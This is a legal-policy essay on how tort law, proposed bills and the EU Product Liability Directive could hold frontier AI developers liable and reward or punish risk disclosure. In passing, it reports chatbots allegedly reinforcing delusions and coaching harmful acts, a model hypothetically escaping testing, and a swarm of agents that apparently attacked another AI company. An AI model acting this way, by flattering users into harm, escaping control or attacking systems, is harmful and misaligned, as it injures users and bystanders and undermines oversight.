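The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision, but its managers went ahead with the car. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. That case included a failure-to-warn claim.

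Punitive damages would have less effect after a catastrophe. If compensation alone would bankrupt the company, the constitutional limit on punitive damages hardly matters. The Supreme Court described that limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), saying that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

### Why catastrophes fit the claim badly

Strict liability for failure to warn applies to products, and the part of a model that helps a terrorist may not count as a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending the doctrine to social media, describes the doctrine as covering tangible products and not services. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when they picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and both needed liver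 transplants. The appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to warn readers about them.

Instructions for growing a virus look much like instructions for picking mushrooms. However, the same court suggested that software might be a product when it fails to work as its maker designed it. A model that gives weapons advice despite being trained to refuse has failed in a similar sense, but a defendant would say that the harm still came from the information.

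A plaintiff could try a warning claim that does not require a product. Plaintiffs suing social media companies in California pleaded one, which they called "non-product negligent failure to warn". In March 2024 the judge in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024) found the claim legally insufficient as written but let them rewrite it.

Some dangerous models never reach a customer. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability cannot cover a model that a company uses internally and that escapes from its testing environment. The company has not sold the model and has no customer it would have warned. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence.

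Victims who never bought or used the product may still be able to sue, since American courts have long allowed bystanders to bring claims over defective products. In 1969, for example, California's Supreme Court allowed such claims by people whose car had been hit by a defective one. But even if victims can sue, there is still the question of who should have received the warning and what that person would have done with it.

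A claim that the developer failed to warn is strongest when a business customer would have acted on the warning. Suppose a biotechnology company connects a model to an automated laboratory. The developer knows the model will help design a dangerous virus if the user describes the work as vaccine research, but doesn't tell the company. A criminal then uses the company's service to make the virus. The company's managers could testify that they would have switched off that function if they had known, and a jury might well believe them.

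If the criminal used an ordinary chatbot account, the families would have to identify somebody else who would have acted on a public report. They might argue that it would have led companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, or a health agency to stockpile a treatment. They would then have to show that one of these organisations would probably have read the report, acted in time and prevented the attack. A presumption that people follow warnings would help very little, because a report that a model gives partial help with viruses contains no specific instruction for a health agency to follow.

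A plaintiff suing for failure to warn has to prove who would have made good use of the information. This is a serious weakness in using such claims to make developers disclose critical risks, because the case for public disclosure is that somebody, not any particular person, might make good use of it.

### The suits against chatbot developers

The early court decisions and complaints come from lawsuits over injuries to individuals, many of them suicides, rather than over critical harms. A court that accepts a failure-to-warn claim about a chatbot and a troubled teenager might not accept one about a pandemic.

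In Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google, Judge Anne Conway let the claims of failure to warn and defective design proceed in May 2025. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, says Garcia's negligence claim survived because she alleged that the developers knew about the product's inherent risks when they released it.

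Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says the judge found that the app was a product, so long as the defect was in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. The second reading seems closer to what she decided, but she was ruling on an early motion and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The distinction between design and ideas would also make product liability claims harder for victims of a chemical weapon, since a recipe is easier to describe as an idea than as a feature of an app.

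Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI should have warned anyone. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. He was not predicting that such lawsuits would fail, since he also thought they could overwhelm and destroy the AI industry.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims for failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The parents say OpenAI did not adequately warn teenagers and their families about psychological dependency and harmful answers, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's summary. Causation is much easier to argue here than after an attack on strangers,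 because parents who had received a clear warning could have taken the app away or watched how their son used it.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped the Raines' case with others against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs say OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" affected people's mental health. One plaintiff, First County Bank, represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. She was not the user, so her case is a little closer to that of a bystander in a catastrophe.

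In June 2026 Kristie Carrier pleaded the same two warning claims in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, which an advocacy group filed in San Francisco on 14 October. The group expected them to join the coordinated cases.

Another October suit cites one of OpenAI's own publications against it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February after ChatGPT allegedly planned a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, requires models to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. Wan's parents argue that the copyright rule shows OpenAI knew how to build the firm limit their daughter needed, according to IBTimes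 UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

The lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University come closest to the harms that frontier AI laws cover, though the attack killed two people, far below the laws' thresholds. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI in federal court over ChatGPT's alleged part in the shooting. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable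 For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended several of the suits, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

In a case like this, "duty to warn" can mean a company's duty to tell people that its product is dangerous, or its duty to tell somebody that a particular user is dangerous. California recognised the second kind of duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and then killed her. A ruling that AI companies must report threatening users would do little to settle whether they must publish test results.

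Google faces a similar dispute over Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who killed himself after using its Gemini chatbot. His family says he had also considered a "mass casualty attack", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the complaints about design were really about what the chatbot said, which raises difficult questions of free speech (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). If courts accept that argument, it could also block many failure-to-warn claims about dangerous instructions.

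State governments took a different route on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes that incident, in which a swarm of the company's agents had probably attacked another AI company. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Of the suits discussed here, these come closest to addressing critical risk, but they target what OpenAI said more than what it left out, so the states would have had fewer grounds to sue a company that had made fewer promises about safety.

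### Ramakrishnan's penalties for silence

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties that do not depend on whether a warning would have changed the outcome. The plaintiff would first have to win an ordinary tort case. The court would then ask whether the developer had also failed to look for the problem, tell anyone about it or take a precaution that others took. If it had, the company or its leaders would owe an additional penalty.

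| What the developer failed to do | Harm it must have caused | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the harmful incident and disclose it to the public or the government (in another version, take reasonable measures to do so) | Any injury for which it is liable in tort | Supracompensatory damages, paid to the plaintiff or the government |
| Employ competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate risks of that kind periodically | Any injury for which it is liable in tort | Supracompensatory damages, paid to the plaintiff or the government |
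| Employ such outsiders | A catastrophe | Officers and directors must personally compensate the victims |
| Use a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly made the difference | A catastrophe | Penalties or supracompensatory damages, and personal liability for officers and directors |

Supracompensatory damages, which exceed the harm done, can offset the advantage of hiding a developer's role in that harm. Suppose a developer's model has caused $100 million of harm, and the victims have a 90 percent chance of winning if the company admits its part but only a 30 percent chance of tracing the harm and winning if it stays quiet. Admitting it then costs the company $90 million on average, and hiding it costs $30 million. To remove the advantage, a court would have to add $200 million to the damages when victims won against a company that had stayed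 quiet, because 30 percent of $300 million is $90 million. If hiding cut the victims' chance to 10 percent, the court would have to add $800 million.

The disclosure proposal covers only harmful incidents, not dangers the company finds in testing. If attackers used a company's model to cause a pandemic, everybody would already know about the pandemic, and the company would have to reveal that its model was used. A company that had hidden an alarming test result for a year could avoid this penalty by promptly reporting the incident. It could also report to the government alone, so the penalty might add nothing to what the public learns.

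The version that excuses a developer that took reasonable measures seems fairer, since a developer cannot always tell that its model has contributed to a crime. But victims would then have to argue about what the developer should have noticed, and they would need its internal records to do so.

The proposals about outside investigators address testing more directly. A developer would find it harder to avoid learning about risks if independent experts were investigating, though Ramakrishnan does not require them to publish what they find. He notes that many leading independent testers used to work for the frontier developers and may still own shares in them, and that they need the developers' permission to use the models. A court would have to decide whether such people were "credibly independent".

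The proposal about precautions could make voluntary disclosure more useful to plaintiffs. If Anthropic published a description of a filter that blocks a certain kind of request, and another company without such a filter caused a catastrophe, the victims could use that description to show what a comparable developer had done. A careful company might like to publish its precautions because its competitors would then have to copy them or accept a greater risk of liability.

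Personal liability matters most when the company cannot pay. An executive might accept a small chance of bankrupting the company but be less willing to risk losing their own house. The purpose would be deterrence, since no executive could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Companies commonly insure their directors and promise to cover their legal costs, so a legislature would probably have to limit those arrangements for personal liability to deter.

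Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. He thinks exposure to liability by its nature discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and that changing how much they must pay is unlikely to fix this. A court also cannot collect more than a company has. Liability may even make companies more reckless, because a company that expects a past accident to bankrupt it has little more to lose and may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it.

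He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, and must empower independent parties to check that they do. He seems to favor regulation more than he once did. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

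Weil has more confidence in tort law. He would allow punitive damages, even without malice, when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it could still afford to. This avoids part of the insolvency problem, but only if such an accident happens first and a jury can estimate that risk.

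### The product liability model bill

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make a developer's silence part of the definition of a defective product. It would also settle the question that made Garcia's case uncertain by classifying a frontier model as a product even when customers use it as an online service, as the European Union's Product Liability Directive already does for software. Courts would attribute harmful outputs to the model even if nobody had foreseen them, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously.

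A state can change its own product law in this way, but it cannot override the Constitution. Google could still argue that Gemini's answers are protected speech, and a future developer could make the same argument about an answer on growing viruses.

The bill keeps the existing ways of proving a defect and adds factors for the court to consider. Usable documentation of the model's limitations and risks is only one of six parts of a reasonable safety protocol, which also include protecting the weights and monitoring the model after release. The court would also consider how well people could control the model and how thoroughly the developer tested it. Documentation, good or bad, would therefore not decide by itself whether a model was defective.

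The separate failure-to-warn clause can make silence a defect in its own right, but it requires warnings only to distributors, deployers and end users, not to the general public. A developer that told every business customer in confidence that its model can help design a pathogen would have a good defence to a claim under this clause, even if the public never heard about the danger.

The clause may fit deployers better than end users. A user who wants to build a weapon will ignore a warning, and most other users don't need one. Deployers can restrict what the model does, so warning them could prevent a disaster.

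The rule about records deals with a different kind of silence. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports, as well as records of who could shut the model down and of any decision to release it despite risks they had identified.

The adverse inference from missing records could help victims where a company never ran a test, because the company would have no results to show and the court could count the gap against it. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims would have to find an expert to explain which test the company should have run. However, the court doesn't have to draw the inference, which applies to missing records, not secrecy. A company would have complied fully if it kept perfect files for six years and showed them to nobody until a court ordered it to.

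The bill gives no protection to a developer that does everything right, and complying with a regulation, voluntary standard or industry practice would not by itself defeat liability. Distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm could each have to pay the victims in full and then recover shares from the others. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers cover its liability. Without this rule, a small business could sign away its protection before learning what the model can do.

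These rules would apply to ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, so courts could work out what counts as an adequate warning before a disaster. But the bill would not solve the problem of proving causation in a warning claim. The families of people killed by an engineered virus would still do better to argue that the model's design was defective.

### Rane's presumption

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane proposes a new default presumption for courts, that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict. People tend to expect an AI system to behave as a person would, and it often doesn't. Its creators are in the best position to find out how it will behave, but they have little reason to do so. Under Rane's proposal, the people who create or use a system would have to supply evidence to rebut the presumption.

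Rane would give weight to developers publishing detailed studies of how the model behaves, including the ways it is likely to fail with ordinary users. Rane would also give weight to independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, data and code that others can check, and a new review whenever someone wants to use the system for a different purpose. If the data and code contained trade secrets or raised security concerns, the developer could let trusted outsiders examine them privately instead of publishing them.

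Rane says that developers who take these steps would be "more protected from litigation risk" and that those who don't would be "fully exposed". This rewards disclosure, so Rane does not fully share the view that openness should not be rewarded. Rane would also allow safe harbours in extraordinary or low-risk cases. But a presumption is much weaker than the immunity in SB 3444, because it mainly determines who must produce evidence.

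The Tesla case shows why this could matter. Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and stepped in, but the jury did not accept this as a complete defense. Under Rane's approach, a court would start by assuming that an ordinary driver could not predict the software's mistakes, and Tesla would have to show what it had done to make them predictable.

How the presumption would work in a negligence case is less clear. A developer that publishes a study showing that its model sometimes gives dangerous chemical advice makes that behaviour more predictable and gives victims good evidence that it could foresee the harm. Rane seems to answer that courts should judge whether the company acted responsibly with what it knew, so a developer that found the problem, published it and fixed it should do well. A developer that published the problem but changed nothing would rebut the presumption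 while strengthening the negligence case against itself.

Some of the facts in Rane's paper don't match current practice. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publicly reveal any testing of how their systems could go wrong, but all three publish system cards or similar reports that describe such tests. A more useful criticism would be that the companies choose the tests and decide how much detail to give.

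Rane's worked examples are a self-driving car and a hiring tool. Each does one job many times, so a representative sample of its ordinary use could reveal a good deal. A general-purpose model may answer millions of harmless questions for every one from someone trying to make a weapon, so a representative sample would probably miss the request that matters most. For critical risks, courts would have to ask whether the developer had deliberately searched for rare and malicious uses, and whether it had told anyone what it found.

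## The case against letting disclosure reduce victims' claims

Some lawyers and campaigners think a company that creates a critical risk should pay for any harm that follows, however openly it described the risk beforehand. Immunity for disclosure and penalties for silence both instead make a developer's liability depend on what it told people. If someone's tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, a clear warning on the gate does not make the neighbour's injuries any less serious.

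Supporters of this view can still want developers to publish what they know, but they object to rewarding disclosure by reducing victims' claims.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The law sometimes holds people to risks they accepted. A skydiver who signs a waiver usually can't sue over a broken ankle. This defence, assumption of risk, requires that the injured person knew about the danger and chose to face it. A business that reads a system card and then connects the model to its own software comes fairly close to meeting that test. Someone who catches an engineered virus on a bus hasn't accepted the risk, even if they had read the system card, because they had no way to refuse it.

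In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court let bystanders sue over defective products. It reasoned that bystanders might deserve more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable manufacturer, while bystanders usually can't.

Victims' lack of consent can't be enough to justify making developers pay for every harm. Pedestrians never agreed to share the streets with cars, yet drivers generally owe them compensation only for careless driving. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested that strict liability is justified when one side imposes a risk that the other does not impose in return. Most drivers impose similar risks on one another, so nobody is much worse off under a rule that requires only care. Someone who stores dynamite endangers neighbours who pose no such risk to them. The few companies training frontier models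 look more like the owner of the dynamite, although the people they put at risk may also use the models.

The argument also depends on what bystanders could do with a warning. Software flaws are the best case for disclosure. Ramakrishnan recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic claimed one of its new models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If a developer reports such flaws to the companies that maintain the software, those companies can write patches, and their customers can install them before an attacker finds the same flaws.

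A warning protects only some of the people at risk, because others depend on someone else to act on it. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, many of which had not installed the patch. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the patients affected had no way to install the patch themselves.

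If a system card reports that a model can help a trained biologist make a virus more contagious, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more strictly, and a health ministry could buy masks. Most readers could do almost nothing. They can't vaccinate themselves against a virus that doesn't exist yet, and a vaccine takes time even after scientists have identified the virus. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020.

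Disclosure protects people only as far as its audience can act on it, and a law that gave every published report the same credit would often reward developers for warnings that protected nobody. A rule that reduced damages only for victims who carelessly ignored a usable warning would be easier to defend. Courts in most American states already reduce a victim's damages when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the injury. A hospital that ignored a specific, usable warning for two months could recover less on that basis, while its patients recovered in full. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended that Congress adjust developers' obligations according to whether a harm can be contained and remedied, which would also treat a pandemic more strictly than a software flaw.

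### A warning does not replace a safer design

Under an older American rule, a seller that gave a warning could assume that people would read and obey it, and a product that was safe when they did so was not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* rejects this rule. Its commentary says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A manufacturer must generally change the design to remove a danger if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. This is because a warning may not reach users, and those it does reach may be inattentive or have little motive to obey.

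The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Company v. Martinez* (1998). Roy Martinez, a mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre onto a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez still won, because the jury accepted that a safer design would have prevented the explosion.

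The principle applies even more clearly to a model that will help make a weapon, because the user may want to cause the harm. Martinez would presumably have obeyed the label if he had absorbed it, but a terrorist who reads that a model gives dangerous chemical advice learns which model to use. Filters that block the advice, or training that makes the model refuse, don't depend on the user's good intentions.

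The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a summary of a proposed federal law on AI products, lists defective design and failure to warn as separate grounds for suing a developer. A good warning could answer a failure-to-warn claim without affecting a claim of defective design.

The rule has a gap, though, because under the *Restatement* the victim of a bad design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. If nobody yet knows how to stop a model from helping a determined expert, a developer could argue that there was no safer design. The victims might answer that the developer should have withheld the model until there was one, but courts have seldom accepted that a product was too dangerous to sell at all.

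Prevention also tends to cost far more than publication. Suppose a company discovers, just before a release, that users can easily get around its filters against biological weapons. Fixing the filters would delay the release and cost $500 million in lost revenue, while describing the danger in general terms in a system card would cost perhaps $2 million in staff time. If the weak filters create a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that does $2 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, so the company ought to fix them. Liability for all of that harm would give it a good reason to do so, but if the system card cancelled its liability, it could save $498 million by publishing the card and releasing the model unchanged.

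Supporters of immunity could fairly say that staff time is the smallest burden of disclosure, since a frank report may also attract lawsuits, worry customers and draw scrutiny from regulators. Those risks may justify some reward for publishing, such as a limit on how plaintiffs can use the report, but not a reward worth more than the precaution the company skipped.

### Weil's case for strict liability

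Weil thinks negligence law will often spare developers liability because courts ask too narrow a question. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he compares developers to a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court would ask whether she drove carefully, but not whether her trip was worth the risk or whether she needed an SUV when a smaller car would have been less dangerous to other people.

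He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the company failed to take an available precaution that would have prevented the injury. They probably wouldn't ask whether it was reasonable to train and release such a powerful model at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling one. If no existing technique would have prevented the harm, the victims would lose.

He thinks product liability would not help them much more. Manufacturing defects, where the rule is strictest, would be rare, because the equivalent for AI would be something like shipping a model with the wrong weights. Design claims again depend on whether a better design was available. He expects companies to meet the duty to warn with plenty of disclaimers, and doubts that these will make the products safe.

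Weil therefore argues that courts should treat training and deploying frontier systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category for uncommon activities that remain dangerous even with reasonable care. He thinks existing doctrine already supports this for anyone who understands the risks, but admits that judges may find it odd to class software development with blasting.

Courts also can't announce a rule before a case reaches them. If AI advances quickly, developers may make their most dangerous decisions before the first major lawsuit ends, so Weil sees a role for legislation. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable if its system did something that would be a tort for a human, unless a user or other intermediary intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. Such a law would cover an agent that broke into a bank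 on its own, but not a terrorist's use of a model to make a virus, because the terrorist intended the result.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would also cover cases involving a terrorist. In its July 2026 summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, the institute argues that requiring victims to prove negligence or a defect is asking the impossible, because only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

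Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, individually or as a class. The state attorney general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not use arbitration clauses or waivers to keep victims out of court. Like the product liability model bill, this bill would not let developers argue in their defense that the AI model acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, each could owe the victims the full damages.

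The bill exempts distributors, universities, end users and businesses that deploy a model, and cancels any contract that makes them cover a frontier developer's losses. Developers do try to shift responsibility this way. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm article, describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A small company that accepted such terms could not pay for a catastrophe, so enforcing them could leave the victims with nothing.

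Exempting every deployer may go too far, since a deployer might have switched off the safeguards that would have prevented the disaster. The bill leaves existing claims in place, so victims could still sue that deployer for negligence, but they would have to prove it was at fault. The developer would be liable even without fault.

Developers are already liable for negligence, so the Institute exaggerates when it says the AI industry faces almost none of the accountability that applies to far less dangerous activities. The bill would mainly affect cases in which a developer had been careful, or had been careless in a way nobody could prove. It would also make the law stricter as harm grew. Strict liability would begin at 100 deaths, the point at which Illinois SB 3444 would have granted immunity. If 99 people died, their families would have to rely on existing claims.

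Under such a law, a system card would have almost no effect on compensation, because it could not excuse the developer and victims would rarely need it to prove what the developer knew.

### Harm too large to pay for

Critics of relying on liability point out that the threat of damages stops deterring a company once the damages exceed what it owns. If the company with the weak filters could pay at most $200 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing that much would cost it $200 million on average. That is less than the $500 million it would spend on the filters, so even under strict liability it would save money by releasing the model as it was. The remaining $1.8 billion of expected harm would fall on other people.

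Weil proposes punitive damages for near-misses to solve this problem. A developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it caused. Weil's fullest statement of the idea, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is listed in Ramakrishnan's footnotes as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

Suppose the weak filters also create a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller incident, in which an attacker infects thirty people before doctors contain the outbreak. An extra award of $180 billion after such an incident would add $1.8 billion to the company's expected costs, which would make fixing the filters much cheaper than leaving them weak, and the company could just about pay it. But if contained outbreaks were no more likely than pandemics, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion to have the same effect, and the company would again be unable to pay most of it. Weil's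 method therefore works only for dangers that usually cause smaller incidents first. Cyberattacks may fit that description, but nobody knows whether engineered viruses do.

The Constitution is another obstacle, since $180 billion would be thousands of times the compensation for thirty illnesses. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed a very high ratio. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far greater losses. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm it had considered in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. The thirty patients could ask a jury to consider that they might have died, but they probably could not collect for the millions of strangers who might have died. A legislature could try to avoid the problem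 by having the company pay a penalty to the state instead.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. The Act requires each reactor's owner to buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all the owners contribute to a shared fund, so each has some interest in how carefully the others operate. But the Act caps the industry's total liability, currently at roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything above that. Copying the Act would mean giving up the principle that whoever creates the risk pays for all the harm.

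Victims can be compensated without a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on AI agents, compares tort liability with two alternatives: immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and transparency, and no-fault schemes that pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault scheme would treat victims the same whether or not the developer had disclosed the risk. Its effect on developers would depend on who paid for it, because a fund financed only by general taxes would give them no reason to be careful.

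### Benefits to everyone else

Strict liability could also discourage useful models. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to an activity's "externalized benefits", meaning the good it does for people who don't pay for it. If a model helps scientists find a new antibiotic, its developer earns a subscription fee from the scientists but nothing from the patients the drug cures.

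Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it does to strangers but can't charge them for the benefits they receive. A model might bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $1 billion as profit, and do $2 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $8 billion better off, but the developer would lose $1 billion and so would probably withhold it. A court in a negligence case can, at least in theory, count the whole $10 billion when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

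This is a serious objection to making developers strictly liable for all harm. Weil's example of the driver weakens it, because courts in practice rarely weigh the value of an activity as a whole. If he is right, a negligence rule would protect the developer of this useful model, but it would equally protect the developer of a useless and dangerous one who had taken the usual precautions.

The objection is also weaker when the rule covers only catastrophes, as the Institute's bill does, because ordinary law would still govern most of a model's everyday risks. A government worried about losing valuable research could fund it directly, rather than have disaster victims subsidise it through unpaid claims.

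### The European rule

The European Union has written part of this view into law. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Software counts as a product, whether installed or used online, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A model released before that date stays under the old law unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

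A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. Warnings are therefore one factor among many. Recital 31, part of the explanatory text that guides courts, says that warnings cannot be enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The public at large includes bystanders, who may not have seen any warning.

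The directive also reduces the problem of evidence that stays inside the company:

1. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use.
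3. If the case is so technically complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

These presumptions would considerably help someone suing over a frontier model, since even an expert might be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. The company can rebut any of them.

An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. But victims of an AI-assisted attack would first have to show that the defect was in the product itself, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice made the same distinction under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said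 minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer would surely argue that a recipe for a nerve agent is information, like the horseradish advice, and the victims would reply that the defect was the failure of the model's safeguards.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though individual countries may restrict this defence. Published safety research could make the defence harder for every developer, because a company can hardly argue that a danger was undiscoverable after a competitor has described it in a system card.

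The directive covers injury, death and some losses of property and data, and only natural persons can claim. A bank that lost a billion euros in a cyberattack would have to sue under some other law.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The 1985 directive let them cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. That amount would cover little of the victims' losses in a catastrophe such as a pandemic. The new directive does not allow such a cap, and the bill that the German cabinet approved in December 2025 drops it. If a country misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the government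 for the delay.

### Congress and public opinion

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own.

On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) first reported the draft, which is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to Trahan's news release on Targeted News Service. Its focus on third parties fits the bystander argument, but a law about agents might do less for people whose attacker had only asked a chatbot for instructions.

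A Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October would keep liability dependent on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. A system card describing an agent's hacking skills would help prove that knowledge, but a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence, which the Future of Life Institute's bill would not allow.

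Trahan's other draft could interfere with state bills like the Institute's. In June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would preserve state laws of general applicability, so ordinary negligence claims should survive, but a state statute that declared the training of frontier models abnormally dangerous might not.

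Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They are preparing legislation that includes company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

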